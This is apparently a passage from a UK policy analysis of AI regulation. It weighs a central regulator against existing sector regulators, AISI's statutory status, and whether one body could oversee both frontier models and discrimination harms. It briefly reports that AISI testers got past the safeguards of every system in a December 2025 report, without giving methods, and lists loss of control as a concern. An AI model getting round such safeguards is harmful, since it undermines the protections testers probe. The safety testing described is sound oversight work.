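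Ministers have taken some steps to strengthen the present system. The Regulatory Innovation Office, which helps regulators update their rules and speed up approvals, runs the fund Narayan mentioned for building regulators' AI expertise. It has also paid for the ICO to study ways of expanding its sandbox. The ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority share their knowledge through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

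Support has been patchy, however. Stephenson said the government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its spending review but never held that conversation with the EHRC. The EHRC is also not a member of the forum, although the two once worked together on a project about fairness in AI. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer called for AI principles to have a statutory basis and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had described the government's approach as "chronically insufficient".

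Ministers plan to create an independent biometrics body, which complicates their argument because it shows they accept that a technology can need its own watchdog. If they do the same for other uses of AI, Britain could have several specialist bodies and still have nobody responsible for the gaps between them.

### Would a central regulator close the gaps?

A central contact point would help people who do not know where to complain. Someone whose benefit claim was wrongly flagged might have grounds to complain to the EHRC about discrimination, the ICO about personal data, and the department about poor administration. One office could take the complaint and send it to the right place. It would not need the power to issue fines, and the existing regulators could set it up together without waiting for an AI Bill.

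In other cases a new regulator might only add another investigation. Ofcom was investigating X over Grok, including whether X had properly considered people's privacy. The ICO, which regulates privacy, was working with Ofcom on the case. A third regulator with its own power to punish X could slow them both down, unless the law gave one regulator the lead.

A new body would also need people who understand machine learning, and many of those already in public service work for Ofcom or AISI. Recruiting them could weaken the regulators that deal with harm now. Setting up the body would take time, since it would first have to find a chief executive and an office. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but its main age checks did not begin until July 2025, even though Ofcom already existed.

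Better coordination has limits too. Breeze thought four members was about right for the forum, because adding more makes it harder to coordinate. That leaves out at least nine regulators with some responsibility for AI. Elizabeth Denham, then the outgoing information commissioner, wanted legal routes for regulators to share information and a power to carry out compulsory audits, which she thought would prevent technology companies from playing regulators off against each other. These changes would be cheaper than a new body, but Parliament would still have to pass them.

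| What the committee wants | Could existing regulators do it with more money alone? |
|---|---|
| Central contact point | Yes, if they agreed to share one |
| Monitoring of AI harms | Largely, if they pooled their data |
| More investigations of discrimination | Yes |
| Binding codes and transparency rules for all AI | No, they would need new law |
| Prior approval or withdrawal of high-risk systems in general | No, they would need new law |

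Parliament could give the missing powers to the existing regulators instead. The ICO might approve hiring tools, for example, and the planned biometrics body might approve police cameras. This would preserve their expertise, but a supplier whose software served banks, employers and councils might need three approvals, each with its own tests. A central regulator is therefore easier to justify for setting common tests and covering uses that nobody supervises closely, such as benefit decisions, than for investigating every complaint about AI. A fairly small body could do those two jobs and delegate the rest, much as Breeze suggested.

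### Is AI like medicine?

Baroness Chakrabarti put her comparison between AI and medicines to the three regulators before she put it to Narayan. She called pharmaceuticals a big business that can do enormous good and a lot of damage, and said nobody would dream of going without a medicines regulator. Breeze replied that AI might be a general-purpose technology, the kind Britain normally leaves to regulators in each sector. He recalled people comparing it to fire and electricity. Electricity is a poor example for his argument, because Britain has a dedicated energy regulator, Ofgem, as well as safety rules for wiring and appliances.

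The medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, so approving it would reveal little about whether a council could safely use it to score benefit claims. Her comparison suits single-purpose software better, since a regulator can test how well it does its one job.

Medicine also has more than one watchdog. The General Medical Council regulates doctors, the ICO protects patients' records, and the competition authority can act against unfair drug prices. Baroness Chakrabarti's example supports having a specialist AI regulator, but not giving it responsibility for everything AI affects.

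### AISI's legal status

In January 2025, the government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. SCL reported that this was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so it would not necessarily have given AISI any power over companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that ministers also planned to make AISI an arm's-length body, which would have made it somewhat more independent of the government.

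By July 2025 ministers sounded less keen. When an MP asked whether they planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Her answer did not formally withdraw the promise of a statutory footing, since the question was about powers. Narayan came closer to withdrawing it in February 2026, when he saw no reason to change AISI's design.

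Putting AISI on a statutory footing would still be worthwhile even if it gained no powers. An Act could list AISI's functions and require it to publish its findings, so ministers could not redirect or silence it without going back to Parliament. It could also make AISI easier to hold to account. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had requested a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week. AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members were unavailable.

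Onwurah reminded Narayan in February that AISI's testers had got past the safeguards of every system covered in its December 2025 report. AISI can tell a developer about such a weakness and help fix it, but it cannot delay the system's release.

The officials who reportedly fear that AISI would lose its early access to models if a new regulator were created have a point. A company's engineers may discuss a problem they only half understand with scientists they trust, but they will be more careful if the conversation could lead to a fine. Goodwill has not always secured access, though. In 2024 Computer Weekly cited a Politico report that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite the companies' promises at the Bletchley Park summit. Narayan says, however, that its access is now unparalleled.

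Parliament could keep testing and punishment apart, as it does in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can legally demand evidence, but its job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority is the regulator. AISI could have a right to examine models, while a separate regulator decided whether to block a release. The law would need to say which dangers AISI had to report to the regulator. Developers might hold back a little more information than they do now, but they could no longer refuse all access.

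### Could one body do both jobs?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the law to guarantee access to frontier models and include a power to stop their release. In its summary, the committee did not say which body should hold these powers. It said that AISI is not a regulator, and that AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies and access to talent must be "protected and strengthened". Simply turning AISI into an enforcement agency would put both at risk.

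| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Everyone who builds or uses high-risk AI | Frontier developers |
| Main concerns | Discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies | Misuse, cyber-attacks and loss of control |
| Main powers | Codes, transparency rules, approval and sanctions | Access to models, incident reports and a power to halt deployment |
| Who decides | An independent regulator | Ultimately the government, accountable to Parliament |

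The last row would be the hardest to combine. Ministers have a good claim to decide how much risk of a catastrophic cyber-attack the country should accept, since they are responsible for national security, but a much weaker claim to decide whether their own benefits software discriminates. A joint regulator would need to take direction from ministers in some cases and be independent of them in others.

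The work is also very different. *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), written by the then technology secretary, describes a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Testing whether a model can help to make a weapon takes specialist scientists and a lot of secrecy, while finding out why an employer's software rejects women takes statisticians, equality lawyers and staff to answer the phone. AISI has little experience of handling complaints from the public. It also belongs to the Cabinet Office, so it would not be independent enough to judge other departments.

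Both committees need experts who can examine a model and check a developer's claims about it. A bias in a frontier model can spread to thousands of hiring tools built on it. AISI could do this technical work for both a frontier regulator and a human rights regulator without deciding cases for either.

A single regulator could have one division for frontier models and another for human rights, so small developers wouldn't have to deal with two offices. But the frontier models division would probably get most of the attention, as those models have this autumn. Parliament would need to give the human rights division its own budget and a duty to investigate complaints. Otherwise, the regulator could move its staff to deal with a warning about a dangerous new model while thousands of people waited to hear why a computer had stopped their benefits.
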